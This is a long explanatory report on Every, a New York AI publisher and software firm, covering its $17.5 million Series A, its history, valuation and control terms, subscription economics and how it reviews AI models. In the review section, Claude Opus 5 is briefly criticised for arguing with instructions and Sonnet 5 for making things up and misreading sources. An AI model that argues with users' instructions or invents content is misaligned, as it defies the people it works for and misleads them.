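# Every's $17.5 million funding round and the business behind it

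## What Every is and what it announced

Every is a New York company of about 35 people that publishes writing about artificial intelligence, builds AI software and trains other companies to use AI. On 25 November 2026 it announced that it had raised $17.5 million in a round led by the venture capital firm IA Ventures. The round was a Series A, which is usually a startup's first large sale of shares to venture investors after smaller "seed" rounds. Garfinkle (2026), in *Every raises $17.5 million at $110 million valuation*, broke the news for Fortune and reported that the round valued the company at $110 million, including the new money. Dan Shipper, the co-founder who runs Every, keeps control of it.

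Every's post about the deal is titled "We raised $17.5 million to make you and your team AI-native". Stanciuc (2026), in *AI media company Every raises $17.5M to help teams become AI-native*, reported for The Next Web that the money will go into one subscription, for individuals and for teams, that combines writing, software and team training. Much of this subscription already existed. In early 2026, Every described itself as offering "ideas, apps, and training" for one price. That training consisted of livestreamed camps and courses for subscribers, while companies that wanted their whole staff trained hired Every as a consultant. The new element therefore seems to be the inclusion of team training in the subscription.

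Shipper told Garfinkle that he expects AI models to keep improving, and to improve faster on the charts than in the work people do with them. "Our job is to fill that gap," he said. Every needs both predictions to hold. If the models stopped improving, its readers would soon have little new to learn, and if the models became so easy to use that an untrained office worker got full value from them on the first try, few people would pay for lessons.

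(An unrelated startup has the same name. The Every in SiliconANGLE's *Back-office stack for startups company Every launches with $9.5M in funding* (2023) handles payroll, taxes and accounting for young companies.)

### The parts of the company and its vocabulary

The publication is the oldest part of Every. It publishes a daily newsletter, a podcast called AI & I, and "Vibe Checks." In the Vibe Checks, as Casey Newton described in Platformer's *The website that created an AI clone of its editor in chief*, staff try out new AI models, often before their release. Every's software studio makes small apps for jobs such as sorting email and taking dictation. Its training and consulting arm studies how large companies work and teaches their employees to use AI. Every also runs conferences, including Thesis: 2027 in Brooklyn, where Garfinkle interviewed Shipper on stage.

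Every's subscription covers its writing, apps, courses and events, and the company calls it the bundle. The word and the reasoning behind it go back to the company's first product.

An AI agent is an AI model that carries out a task in several steps, using software tools, with little supervision. Reuters' *Former Meta executives raise $15 million for AI assistant startup* defines agents as systems that use AI "to perform actions on their own". A chatbot answers one question at a time, whereas an agent asked for a weekly sales report would find the figures, write the report and post it. Every sells an agent that works inside Slack, the office messaging program. AI Engineer's *AI media, productivity software, and consulting* lists reports and follow-ups among the recurring tasks customers can give it.

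"AI-native" is a marketing term with no agreed measure. It usually describes a person, team or company whose ordinary work is organised around AI tools from the start. Investors also apply it to products. *From Legacy to AI-Native*, by the venture firm GV, uses it for sales software designed around AI from the start, regardless of how the customers work.

*Every's Master Plan: Part II* (Every, 2025) presented the company as a new model for AI-native businesses. At that time a single person ran most of its products, everyone was a generalist, the writers built software and the builders wrote. In the same essay, Shipper said the consulting firm McKinsey could not teach big companies to use AI well because it was not AI-native, but he named no test that McKinsey had failed. The closest he came to a test was his description of a habit at Every, where everyone turns to AI first for every task.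 A manager could check for that habit in any office. Doing so would show how often people use the tools, but not whether their work had improved, and improving the work is Shipper's aim.

### From two newsletters to an AI company, 2020–2024

Every began with newsletters rather than AI. Shipper had sold his first software startup, Firefly, in 2014, as he was leaving college. In 2019 he started Superorganizers, a newsletter of interviews about how productive people arrange their work. At Thanksgiving that year he called Nathan Baschez, a friend who had been the first employee of the newsletter platform Substack, and pitched him the earliest version of the company. *How We Became Every* (Every, 2023) tells the story from Shipper's side. Baschez started a newsletter on business strategy, Divinations, and both men began charging readers.

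On 13 April 2020, Shipper and Baschez began selling Divinations and Superorganizers as a bundle. Separately, Divinations cost $20 a month and Superorganizers $15. *Introducing the Superorganizers + Divinations Bundle!* (Shipper and Baschez, 2020) offered both for $15 to anyone who signed up within 24 hours, and for $20 after that. The number of paying subscribers almost doubled overnight.

A bundle can attract readers who wouldn't buy either newsletter separately. For example, a reader might be willing to pay up to $14 a month for the strategy newsletter and $8 for the productivity one, which is too little to buy either at its separate price. The pair is worth $22 to this reader, so they buy it at $20, and sending one more email costs the publisher almost nothing. Each newsletter added at the same price brings in a few more people like this. The founders planned to do this two months later.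 Every's *Superorganizers & Divinations have merged!* (2020) renamed the package Everything and promised to keep adding newsletters without raising the price.

In January 2021 they left Substack for a platform they had built themselves, raised $600,000 in a round led by Bedrock Capital, and shortened the name to Every. They planned the company as a "writer collective". According to Axios' *Newsletters are growing up and leaving the coop* (2021), writers worked autonomously but could call on editors, and those with a newsletter in the bundle got about half of the subscriber revenue they brought in. Every attributed that revenue by asking subscribers whose writing they had mainly signed up to read. Shipper told Axios the aim was to measure "who would leave with you if you left the bundle". When Every announced its new name, it said it hoped to cover every industry and job role eventually, but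 did not mention AI.

Every's move into AI began with a side project. Baschez had returned from paternity leave missing making software. He was also frustrated with Google Docs, where he had spent most of three years writing and editing, and curious about GPT-3, OpenAI's language model at the time. On nights and weekends he built Lex, a word processor with AI in it. Most of the friends who tried the prototype were polite, and a few loved it. Every launched Lex in October 2022, more than a month before ChatGPT came out. About 25,000 people signed up within a day, a figure given in the subtitle of Every's *How Lex Happened* (2022). Shipper, who by his own account had only partly committed to earlier technology booms, decided to commit fully to this one and write only about AI.

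The success of Lex split the partnership. In Every's *Announcing Lex's $2.75m Seed Round, Led by True Ventures*, Baschez recalled wondering how much of the excitement was about Lex and how much was about GPT-3. He also concluded that it made no sense to run a software business suited to venture capital inside a media company. Shipper agreed at the time, and in August 2023 Lex became a separate company with Baschez as chief executive. Three years later, Shipper has taken venture money for that same combination. He described Every to Garfinkle as a media company and a technology company "kind of smushed together".

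The spin-out came in a bad year for Every. Traffic began to fall in mid-2023, according to *Every's Master Plan* (Every, 2024). Shipper blamed this mainly on X, formerly Twitter, which sent far fewer readers to outside articles after Elon Musk took over. The initial excitement about ChatGPT had also faded, so a piece about AI had to be better to spread. Then Baschez, one of Every's most popular writers, left. Monthly revenue started to shrink, though Shipper did not say by how much. This frightened him because Every was running at about break-even, so less revenue meant less money for the writing that brought it in.

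Shipper responded first on the editorial side. He hired Kate Lee from the publisher Stripe Press as editor in chief and, because X was now promoting video, started a video podcast in November 2023. By July 2024 it had drawn 740,000 views on X. But the audience was growing more slowly than before, and Shipper began to look for ways to earn more from existing subscribers, including software. In May 2024 Every took on Brandon Gell, who had sold an insurance technology startup, to develop software and services for the paid subscription (Every, 2024).

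Within months, the studio had released a writing tool, Spiral, and a test version of a file organiser, Sparkle. Every's *Building an AI Media and Software Empire* (2024) reported that Spiral had 4,000 sign-ups in August, weeks after its release; Lex had drawn six times as many in a day. In October, Every made the arrangement permanent, with Gell in charge, and hired five more entrepreneurs to start products (Every, *Introducing Every Studio*, 2024). The logic was the same as for the 2020 bundle, with apps in place of newsletters. An app that might struggle as a standalone business could still give readers another reason to subscribe or stay.

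### The four-step loop

The 2024 master plan described the company as a pyramid. The base was writing for a mass audience, the middle was the subscription, and the top was courses and consulting for the few who could pay much more. Cash from the upper levels paid for more writing. The pyramid shows how Every turns readers into revenue, but not where the writers get their material. The second master plan, from September 2025, explained that with a four-step loop.

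The first step is to use AI for everything, which Shipper calls "We live in the future". He argues that nobody can understand a new technology by thinking about it, so the staff have to use it to write, edit, code and run the office. Second, they write about what they notice, which gives readers something to use and helps the staff put what they are doing into words. Third, they build what is missing. A product starts as one person's fix for their own problem, and Every releases it to subscribers if colleagues start using it. The last step is to teach other companies what has worked, by studying how each one operates and training its people on ChatGPT and similar tools.

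Shipper drew two commercial conclusions from this. The first is that an experiment at Every can justify its cost as an article even when no product follows, whereas most companies book research and development as an expense. Spiral began as an article. The second is that although anyone can now clone a single app cheaply, a rival would find it much harder to reproduce Every's apps, writing, audience and brand together.

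The master plan is the company's account of itself, and some parts are better supported than others. The step from writing to software is well supported, since Lex came out of an editor's irritation with Google Docs three years before anyone at Every drew the loop. The step from Every's own habits to its clients' needs is less certain. Every had 15 full-time employees in September 2025, nearly all of them enthusiasts who had chosen to work this way, while a bank or an insurer has departments, fixed job descriptions and many employees who didn't choose it. Shipper addressed this difference when he wrote that consulting taught Every where AI works at large companies and where it doesn't, so the fourth step is also meant to correct the first.

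Shipper also expected consulting to become a way to sell the Every subscription to large companies. The team subscription he is now raising money to build looks like the product he would sell them.

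## The price of the round and who controls the company

The money for that product came from a priced round, in which a company and its investors agree on the company's value and the investors buy shares at a price based on it. Nearly every venture deal worked this way until the mid-2000s, according to Holloway's *Choosing a Financing Structure*, a guide for founders. Many startups now put off setting a price in their first rounds by taking money that converts into shares later.

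The price of a share is the pre-money valuation, which is what the two sides think the company is worth before the new money arrives, divided by the number of existing shares. Garfinkle reported only the post-money valuation of $110 million, but subtracting the $17.5 million raised gives a pre-money valuation of $92.5 million. Every's share count isn't public. If there were 10 million existing shares, each would cost $9.25, and $17.5 million would buy about 1.89 million new ones. The new investors would then own 15.9% of the total of about 11.89 million shares. A different share count would change the share price but not that percentage, because $17.5 million is 15.9% of $110 million.

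The existing shareholders keep all their shares, but each share is now a smaller part of the company. Someone who owned 60% of Every before the round would own about 50.5% after it.

The 15.9% is calculated as if all of the money bought new shares at a single price. Founders and early employees sometimes sell some of their own shares in a round like this. If that happened here, part of the $17.5 million went to them rather than the company, and the pre-money value was higher than $92.5 million.

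The earlier shareholders may also have ended up with less than the remaining 84.1%. Startups set aside a pool of shares for employees, and Holloway's *Determining How Much to Raise* lists its size as something founders and investors may negotiate. By convention, a new pool comes out of the pre-money value, so it reduces the earlier shareholders' stake and not the new investors'. If a new pool made up 10% of the company after the deal, $11 million of the $92.5 million would be shares that nobody owned yet, and the earlier shareholders would hold about 74%.

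### The investors, and a deal with no rival bids

Jesse Beyroutey, a partner at IA Ventures, led the round. startups.gallery's *IA Ventures* describes the firm as a seed-stage investor, founded in 2010, that backs software businesses "ahead of product-market fit", meaning before they have shown that enough people want their product. Its past investments include Datadog and The Trade Desk. Every, a six-year-old publisher with thousands of paying subscribers, doesn't fit that description well, and Beyroutey's history with Shipper probably explains the deal better than the firm's usual strategy.

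Betaworks, a New York startup investor, also took part, as did Nicholas Thompson, the chief executive of The Atlantic. Every's one-line summary of the deal also mentions unnamed "others". In his post on X, Shipper also tagged Alex Rattray, founder of the software company Stainless, but that does not confirm that Rattray invested. The amount each investor contributed is not public.

Shipper and Beyroutey are close friends who went to college together, and Shipper took the deal straight to Beyroutey. "I didn't shop the deal," Shipper told Garfinkle. A founder raising a Series A would normally pitch several firms over a few weeks so that their offers arrive at about the same time. Each firm then knows it could lose the deal to another that pays more or asks for fewer rights. If a second firm had valued Every at $140 million including the new investment, for example, the same $17.5 million would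 have bought 12.5% of the company instead of 15.9%.

A founder who skips this step saves weeks of meetings and avoids the risk that several firms say no and others hear about it. The founder can also more easily ask for unusual terms from someone who already understands the business, which seems to have mattered most to Shipper. He had some reason to expect a poor reception elsewhere. On the podcast The Next New Thing in autumn 2025, he recalled investors who looked down on him for running a newsletter and wanted to know when he would do something real. An auction among such investors might have produced a lower price or no offer at all.

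So it isn't clear that Shipper gave up any money, but he did give up the evidence of Every's value that rival bids would have provided. Two friends agreed on the $110 million price, and it could as easily be too high as too low. It is a large multiple of the revenue Every last published. The remaining check is that Beyroutey will have to justify the price to the people who supply most of the venture firm's money.

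### What "full control" could mean

Shipper says he keeps full control of Every, but the known ownership figures don't show whether he does. The shares that the new investors didn't buy belong to Shipper, earlier investors and probably Baschez and some of the staff, and Shipper's own stake is not public. Even if it were, its size alone wouldn't show whether he controls the company, because control also depends on the terms in the company's legal documents.

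In an ordinary corporation, the shareholders elect a board of directors. The board appoints the chief executive and can dismiss them, and it approves large decisions such as issuing new shares. Venture investors usually hold preferred shares, while founders hold common shares. According to an episode of the a16z podcast, from the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz, one advantage of the standard American corporation is that it can have several classes of share, each with different rights.

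A founder can keep control by holding shares with extra votes. If the founder's shares carry ten votes each and everyone else's carry one, the founder needs only a little over 9% of the shares to outvote all the other shareholders combined. A founder can also keep the right to fill most of the board. On a board of three where the founder names two directors, the lead investor can object to a decision but can't stop it.

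Neither of these removes the investors' vetoes. Preferred shares normally come with a list of decisions that need the investors' consent, such as selling the company, issuing shares that rank above theirs or taking on a lot of debt. A founder with 90% of the votes could run the company day to day but still be unable to sell it without that consent. For Shipper to have literally full control, the investors would have had to give up most of that list. He told Garfinkle that Beyroutey had put him in a position "where I make all the decisions", which suggests that they gave up a good deal of it, although he was describing the arrangement rather than citing a contract term.

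Every has not disclosed which of these arrangements it uses, if any. Neither Garfinkle's article nor Stanciuc's mentions a class of shares, the makeup of the board or a limit on vetoes.

The Lex spin-out suggests why the details matter. Baschez wrote in Every's announcement that separating the two companies took longer than anyone expected, and that he and Shipper reached a deal that satisfied everyone, "including Every's investors". He didn't say whether those investors could have blocked it. They had put in well under $1 million in total, but the founders still had to take their wishes into account. The new investors have put in at least 25 times as much.

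Shipper is also changing his title to "Philosopher King", after the rulers in Plato's *Republic*, who govern because they are wise. When Garfinkle teased him about it, Shipper said the change was symbolic, and that in a normal venture deal it would be "completely off the table and ridiculous". The title gives him no legal power. It is weak evidence that the investor is relaxed, since a board worried about who runs the company would probably have asked for a more conventional title.

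### Who gets paid first

Control over decisions is separate from who gets the money if the company is sold. Preferred shares usually carry a liquidation preference, which is the right to be repaid before common shareholders receive anything. Every's actual terms are not public, so the following hypothetical example uses the most common version. When the company is sold, investors can either take back what they put in or convert their preferred shares to common shares and take their percentage of the price.

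If a buyer paid $50 million for Every, the new investors' 15.9% stake would bring them $7.95 million as common shareholders. They would therefore use the preference and take $17.5 million, leaving $32.5 million for everyone else. The table shows the same choice at other prices and leaves out debts, fees and any preference that earlier investors hold.

| Sale price | Investors use the preference | Investors convert to common shares | Left for everyone else |
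|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | **$10 million** | $1.6 million | nothing |
| $50 million | **$17.5 million** | $7.95 million | $32.5 million |
| $110 million | $17.5 million | $17.5 million | $92.5 million |
| $250 million | $17.5 million | **$39.8 million** | $210.2 million |

(Bold marks the larger payment, which the investors would choose.)

The two payments are equal at a sale price of $110 million, the post-money valuation. Above that price the investors do better by converting, and between $17.5 million and $110 million they receive the same amount whatever the buyer pays. A sale at $100 million would leave the other shareholders with $82.5 million, a good result for a company that had taken so little outside money before, while the investors would only get their money back. Founders and investors tend to disagree about such offers, which is why investors usually want a veto over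 a sale. If Shipper really can decide alone, the preference would be the investors' main protection against a sale at a low price, and one would expect them to have kept it.

A harsher version, the "participating" preference, lets the investors take their $17.5 million and then also share in what is left, which would give them about $22.7 million of a $50 million sale. Another promises investors twice their money back before anyone else is paid. A founder who negotiates hard for control sometimes accepts terms like these in exchange. There is no sign that Shipper did, but the valuation and other headline figures wouldn't show it.

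The $110 million post-money valuation is the price of a new preferred share multiplied by the total number of shares, including common shares, which don't have the preference. A common share is worth less than a preferred one as long as there is a real chance of a sale below $110 million, so the whole company is probably worth somewhat less than its valuation.

TBPN Digest's *Dan Shipper on Claude 4, Every's $2M 'SIF seed' round* (2025) reports that most of the products Every has incubated are separate limited liability companies. If so, Every's shareholders benefit from these products only to the extent that Every owns the companies behind them. But the digest is an automated summary of an interview and gets several names wrong, including the name of the round in its title, so this needs confirmation from Every.

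### The "sip seed" of 2025 and the change of course

Every had raised very little before this round. Eric Stromberg made Bedrock's investment in the 2021 round alongside individual investors, and the founders planned to use the money to add writers to the bundle. Axios reported that round as $600,000, a figure Shipper still cites, but The Information later reported $700,000 without explaining the difference.

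The second round, in May 2025, was unusual because Every could draw the money as needed instead of receiving it all at once. LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman and the venture firm StartingLine led a group that committed up to $2 million. Will England of the investment firm Walleye Capital also took part. Shipper called it a "sip seed round" in *So, We Raised Some Money* (2025). He told The Information that it was "a little bit like a line of credit", and that he hadn't wanted to stare at a pile of cash in a bank account. By autumn, Every had drawn about $500,000.

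A line of credit is an imperfect comparison, because a bank expects repayment with interest, while seed investors normally expect shares. Every has not said what these investors receive. The usual instrument for a young startup is a SAFE, or simple agreement for future equity. *SAFE dominates early stage* (2025), a post on the forum of the share-management company Carta, explains that investors provide money now and receive shares later, usually at the next priced round. Many SAFEs cap the valuation at which the money converts. If the sip seed was a SAFE with a cap of, say, $25 million, the $500,000 would have become 2% of Every just before the Series A money came in. At the Series A's own pre-money value, the same sum would have bought about 0.5%. Drawing the money slowly would then have benefited the existing owners a lot, since they would have given up no shares for money they never drew.

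Shipper gave two reasons for taking so little. One was that AI let a small staff do more, so Every needed only enough to try new experiments quickly. The other was that he wanted investors who would answer the phone, but a sum small enough "that we can keep being weird". On The Next New Thing, he described a trade-off between getting the most out of a single opportunity and playing around with new ones, and said Every tried to do both while running at about break-even. The second master plan, published at about the same time, said Every didn't want to grow at all costs.

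He had also told his first investors that theirs might be the last money Every ever raised. He said on the podcast that the 2025 investors knew he probably wouldn't raise a Series A of $10 million or $30 million from a firm like Sequoia in the next 18 months. About a year later he raised $17.5 million, roughly 16 times what Every had raised by the time of that interview.

Shipper's public explanation is mostly about how he raised the money. He told Garfinkle that the important thing was to take it in a way that served Every's goals and didn't require the company "to sacrifice our soul". Having a friend as lead investor and keeping control are his answers to the worry that had kept the earlier rounds small. They don't explain why a company that could do more with less now needed a much larger sum. The planned team subscription is part of the reason, since selling to companies generally takes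 salespeople and support staff that a newsletter doesn't need.

Hiring is probably another part. In August 2026, three months before the announcement, Shipper told Platformer that Every didn't have "a ton of funding". He added that a company in that position should hire only when it has to, and that Every had needed to. It grew from about 15 people in mid-2025 to about 35 by the time of the round. If each of those 20 extra people costs $200,000 a year, which is an assumption and not Every's figure, they add $4 million to its annual costs, twice the sip seed.

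## How the subscription earns money and how the model reviews work

Garfinkle reports that Every has about 130,000 unpaid subscribers and almost 10,000 paid ones, so roughly 7% of the people on its list pay. A new reader's chance of eventually paying could be higher, because the list includes recent signups who may still decide to pay.

Free readers get some of the writing and limited previews of the apps before they reach a paywall. In July 2026, for example, staff writer Katie Parrott emailed readers Every's overall verdict on Anthropic's new AI model, Claude Sonnet 5, with a list of the tests behind it. Free readers of Every's *Vibe Check* (2026) on the website could also see short verdicts from five staff members, but only subscribers could read the benchmarks and the detailed sections on coding, writing and office work.

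Live classes and deadlines help turn readers into subscribers. In August 2025 Shipper emailed free readers that the price was going up that day and gave them 48 hours to buy a year at the old price of $200. The offer ended just after a livestreamed camp on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Every ran eight camps in 2025, with 5,395 participants by its own count.

### What subscribers pay and what they get

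In November 2026 Every offered a free plan and three paid ones.

| Plan | Price | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| Free | $0 | Free newsletters and limited app previews |
| Monthly | $30 a month ($360 a year) | All essays and guides, the archive, live workshops, the apps, prompt libraries and model reviews |
| Annual | $288 a year | The same as Monthly |
| All Access | $625 a year | The same, plus credits and discounts from other AI companies, monthly office hours with the staff and early access to new apps |

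The annual plan costs a fifth less than twelve monthly payments, and Every gives new annual subscribers a 14-day free trial. The plans page lists an agent for Slack, a dictation app called Monologue, and Compound Engineering, a set of skills for coding agents. Compound Engineering is named after Every's method of recording the lessons from each coding task so that agents do the next one better. A year earlier, Every advertised the subscription at the same price with Monologue and three other apps, for email, writing and organising files.

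Platformer gave the price as $20 a month in August 2026, which was probably out of date. TBPN Digest's *Dan Shipper launches Kora* (2025), another automated interview summary, lists the price as $20 in June 2025, two months before Shipper's email announced the increase to $30. Some long-standing subscribers may still pay the old rate.

All Access costs $337 more than the annual plan. It lifts the usage limits on Every's writing and email apps, according to Every's *What is All Access*, but its main attraction is the Builder Pack, a collection of offers from companies whose tools Every uses. Every's *Builder Pack partners eligibility and redemption* lists OpenAI's offer as a month of ChatGPT Business for up to two people and $1,000 to spend within three months on Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Every said when it introduced All Access that the pack also includes a month of Claude Max, one of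 Anthropic's paid plans, and three months of Google AI Pro.

Every has variously valued the pack at over $7,000, over $8,000 and, in its *All Access*, over $9,000. These totals assume that the subscriber would otherwise have bought everything at full price. A small software team that was about to spend $1,000 on Codex would recover more than the $625 from that offer alone. Every's *OpenAI Builder Pack offer* limits the Codex offer to Business accounts, "while supplies last," so someone with a personal ChatGPT account would get nothing from it.

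Shipper said on his podcast that the pack's launch had brought Every "the largest subscription revenue increase" in its history within a week. He didn't give the amount.

### Subscription revenue and the valuation

The usual measure for a subscription business is annual recurring revenue (ARR), which is current subscription income expressed as a yearly rate. Every's latest disclosed figures are $2 million of ARR and $3 million of overall revenue as of February 2026. The $110 million valuation is 55 times that ARR and about 37 times the overall revenue. But the revenue figures were nine months old when Every announced the deal, and the company has grown since.

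Subscription revenue in November can be roughly estimated from the number of subscribers. If 10,000 people each paid $288 a year, it would be $2.88 million a year. If they all paid at the monthly rate, it would be $3.6 million. The valuation would then be about 31 to 38 times subscription revenue. If consulting, events and sponsorship still brought in about $1 million a year, which is the difference between Every's two February figures, the valuation would be about 24 to 28 times total revenue.

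Actual subscription revenue could fall outside this range. If half the subscribers still paid $200 a year and the rest paid $288, it would be only $2.44 million. It may also be lower because some paid subscribers came through Every's November conference, which Every expected 400 people to attend. Tickets cost $1,300 or more and, as Every told readers by email, included a year of All Access. Separate sales of All Access would raise revenue. If 1,000 of the 10,000 subscribers had bought it and the rest were on the annual plan, revenue would be about $3.2 million. Team plans would add more, but Every doesn't publish how many it has sold.

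A buyer paying 31 to 38 times subscription revenue is paying mostly for growth. If Every were eventually worth ten times its subscription revenue, a multiple chosen only for illustration, it would need $11 million of that revenue to justify $110 million, or about 38,000 subscribers at $288 each. Reaching that number from its current list would mean getting 27% of readers to pay, up from 7%. That seems unlikely, so Every needs either a much larger audience or customers who buy many subscriptions at once. Its team subscription is an attempt to attract such customers.

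### How fast subscriptions have grown

In his second master plan, in September 2025, Shipper put ARR at about $1.2 million and said it had grown by an average of 15% a month over the previous three months. If that rate had continued for the 14 months until the funding announcement, ARR would have reached about $8.5 million. It reached $2.88 million, which works out to average growth of about 6.5% a month.

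The intermediate figures show roughly when growth slowed. The first one in the table comes from *Founder Features*, a profile published by Mercury, which provides banking services to startups. The last row is the estimate above.

| Date | ARR | Average monthly growth since the previous figure |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | $1 million | |
| September 2025 | $1.2 million | 6% |
| February 2026 | $2 million | 11% |
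| November 2026 | $2.88–3.6 million (estimate) | 4–7% |

The June figure doesn't fit Shipper's 15% monthly growth. If ARR had grown that fast for three months to reach $1.2 million, it would have started at about $790,000. Someone may have rounded that up to $1 million for Mercury, or the 15% may have been an average of uneven months. The price increase also fell within those three months, and the 48-hour offer probably brought some later sales forward. Three months were too short to project from, and Shipper didn't promise that the rate would continue.

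Some slowing was likely in any case. Growing by 15% in a month means adding the equivalent of 625 annual subscribers at $1.2 million of ARR and 1,500 at $2.88 million, after replacing everyone who cancels. The estimated rate for 2026, 4% to 7% a month, is still fast, at roughly 60% to 120% a year.

Revenue has also grown faster than the audience. Every had more than 120,000 email subscribers in February, and the November figures add up to about 140,000, an increase of up to 17%. Estimated ARR rose by at least 44% over the same period. Most of the recent revenue growth seems to have come from selling more to existing readers, which was Shipper's plan when traffic from X collapsed. The Builder Pack fits that plan, and it also made the AI labs part of the product Every sells to its readers.

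### How Every makes a Vibe Check

Every published 33 Vibe Checks in 2025, one every 11 days on average. Kate Lee, the editor in chief, calls them Every's version of breaking news. In Every's *'AI & I' with Kate Lee*, she and Shipper described how the staff make them, using the example of OpenAI's Codex 5.3 and Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which came out at the same time in February 2026.

A lab often gives Every a model before its public release, under an embargo, an agreement not to publish before a set time. The notice can be very short. Staff use the model for their own jobs. An engineer might build a feature with it, an editor might give it a draft, and someone else might ask it to analyse the company's accounts. Testing the February models took an intense week. Most of the testers aren't professional writers and have other work to do. Lee thinks this makes the reviews good, "because they use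 this stuff for their jobs."

Everyone posts their impressions in a shared chat channel. In February, Shipper had Cowork, an AI agent made by Anthropic, condense the channel into a document and keep it updated. He then used AI to turn the document into a web page. This meant an Anthropic product summarised the notes for a comparison between Anthropic's model and OpenAI's. Shipper and Lee didn't discuss whether this could tilt the summary. Lee does ask the testers to check that the text reflects what they said, so they have a chance to catch mistakes.

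The labs hear Every's opinion before readers do. Shipper told Platformer that the labs ask for it because they want to improve the model and would rather learn about a problem from Every than from many customers. In February he sent one of the two companies a PDF of the notes at 2 a.m. to warn it of what was coming, which he said caused "some unintentional chaos."

The published review combines an overall judgement with verdicts from named staff members. Every calls these verdicts the Reach Test because each person says whether they would reach for the model in their own work. The ratings run from "Paradigm shift" down to "Trash release." Readers can look for the reviewer whose job is most like their own and ignore the average.

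### The review of Claude Sonnet 5

Sonnet is the middle model in Anthropic's range, between the cheap and quick Haiku and the stronger, more expensive Opus. Anthropic released Sonnet 5 on 30 June 2026. Every published its review two days later under the headline "A Model Pitched for Everyone Impresses No One."

The review checks Anthropic's marketing claims. Every found it mostly true that this was the most "agentic" Sonnet so far, meaning the best at carrying out tasks by itself, but said the model sometimes stopped asking questions too early. Every called the claim that Sonnet 5 performs close to Opus 4.8 at a lower cost "shaky." At its highest effort setting, which makes a model work longer on a problem, Sonnet 5 only matched Opus 4.8 at a low-to-medium setting, and it cost more per task. Every still caught Sonnet 5 making things up or misreading sources, but found more support for Anthropic's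 claims about less flattery and more reliable refusals of unsafe requests.

The individual tests were small and practical. Kieran Klaassen, who built Every's email app, ran his own coding tasks and watched the model go in loops for three hours on a broken build. Austin Tedesco, the head of growth, asked Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8 for the same follow-up email to people who had attended a camp. Opus responded with questions first, then produced a draft he could nearly send, while Sonnet's version would have needed rewriting line by line. Mike Taylor found that Sonnet 5 handled the company's PowerPoint template without major mistakes. Jack Cheng, an editor, enjoyed using it for interface design until a better model became available again.

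Tests like Tedesco's are useful because they compare models directly on a real task, but they are easy to get wrong. He compared only one email from each model, and a model can answer the same request well one time and badly the next. He also knew which model had written each email. A blind test with ten requests would have been stronger evidence, but it would have taken more time away from his job.

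Outsiders reached similar conclusions about cost, which they could also measure. AI companies charge by the token, a unit of text that is often shorter than a word. In a test from 6 July, Microsoft (2026) found Sonnet 5 a third cheaper per token than its predecessor, Sonnet 4.6. But in 60 runs of software design tasks with each model, Sonnet 5 used 12 times as many tokens at the median. If the mix of cheap and expensive tokens stayed the same, the typical task would have cost about eight times as much. The AI blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Sonnet 5 Is Not Frontier But Has Its Uses*, also concluded that Sonnet 5 saved little money, and noted that it had cost more than Opus on a widely used set of tests. Anthropic (2026) wrote in its technical report that the model did not advance the company's "capability frontier."

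Every's review looks unfair to Anthropic on price. Taylor compared Sonnet's $3 per million tokens with the $2 he was paying for Google's Gemini, and gave the difference as a reason to stay with Gemini. According to Mowshowitz, however, $3 was the price after an introductory period, and Microsoft's price list that week also had Sonnet 5 at $2. At that price the two models cost the same per token, though the number of tokens Sonnet used still counts against it.

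These outside tests don't settle whether Every was right about the model's writing or judgement, which depend more on the person using it and also on that person's tools. Three weeks later, Shipper and Parrott (2026), in *Vibe Check*, criticised Claude Opus 5 for arguing with instructions and working badly with Every's plugins, including Compound Engineering. Readers who don't use those plugins might have had less trouble with it. A Vibe Check is therefore most reliable for people who already work the way Every does, and a growing share of its subscribers may do so, since Every teaches them how.

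### Whether the reviews are independent

Every depends on the companies it reviews in several ways. A lab can refuse to provide its next model early, and a review that appears a week after everyone else's is worth much less. Every's apps and staff also use the labs' models. In 2025 it sent 92.6 billion tokens to OpenAI's models and 236 million to Anthropic's. The second number looks too low for a company that favors Claude Code, and may leave out work done on flat-rate plans. Employees of both labs were advertised as speakers at Every's November conference, including OpenAI's Andrew Ambrosino, whom Every's *Thesis* listed.

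The Builder Pack adds a more direct commercial tie, because All Access subscribers pay Every partly for credits supplied by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. If one of these companies withdrew its offer after a harsh review, Every's subscription would be less attractive. Every hasn't published its agreements with them, so it isn't clear whether they can withdraw at will or whether either side pays the other.

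Shipper says this kind of reviewing is valuable because the labs can't do it themselves. "No one trusts a model company to tell you where they objectively sit," he told Platformer, and he expects Every to remain an arbiter between them however good the models become. He admitted that conversations with the labs occasionally get heated, but said they know he is trying to help them make better AI.

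Shipper is right that customers need someone else's opinion, since a lab has an obvious reason to rank its own model highly. But this shows only that there is demand for an independent reviewer, not that Every is one, and a reviewer with no commercial ties to the labs would meet the same demand. His stronger argument would be that readers provide most of the money. Nearly 10,000 people pay Every partly for honest advice on which model to use, and they would notice if it kept recommending bad ones. Before the Builder Pack, this gave Every a clear financial reason to be candid. Now some of those readers are also paying for the labs' credits, and they might renew for the discounts even if they trusted the reviews less.

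Every's record so far is good evidence that it is willing to criticise. It published two unfavourable reviews of Anthropic models within a month in 2026. It also doesn't consistently favour one lab. In August 2025 it called OpenAI's GPT-5 "a step backward" for advanced work with coding agents, and in February 2026 it named Anthropic's Opus 4.6 the best coding model it had tested. Anthropic was still among the Builder Pack partners on Every's subscription page in November, four months after the Sonnet review.

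That review was a fairly mild test of the relationship, though, because the models Every recommended over Sonnet 5 included Anthropic's own Opus 4.8 and Fable, which cost more per token. A reader who followed the advice might well have stayed with Anthropic and spent more. A review that sent Anthropic's best customers to OpenAI would put the relationship at greater risk, and readers can't tell whether Every has ever softened such a review.

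Lee declares one bias in Every's published policy, *Every's Editorial Guidelines*: the company is excited about AI. She writes that funders, clients and sponsors have no say in what Every publishes, apart from content marked as advertising or sponsored. Every promises to disclose when its investors appear in its coverage and, where relevant, when a reviewer already prefers a particular tool. The rules are sensible, but they don't mention early access, feedback to the labs before publication or the Builder Pack credits. A lab that gives Every a model in advance and supplies credits to its subscribers isn't necessarily a funder, client or sponsor. The free part of the Sonnet 5 review has no note on whether Anthropic provided the model early.

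Other publications about AI are stricter. Transformer's *Editorial standards and ethics* bars accepting gifts worth more than about $50 from companies or sources, and Transformer takes no advertising or sponsorship. Every would lose part of its income if it refused advertising and sponsorship, and the gift rule doesn't quite apply because the credits go to subscribers, not reviewers.

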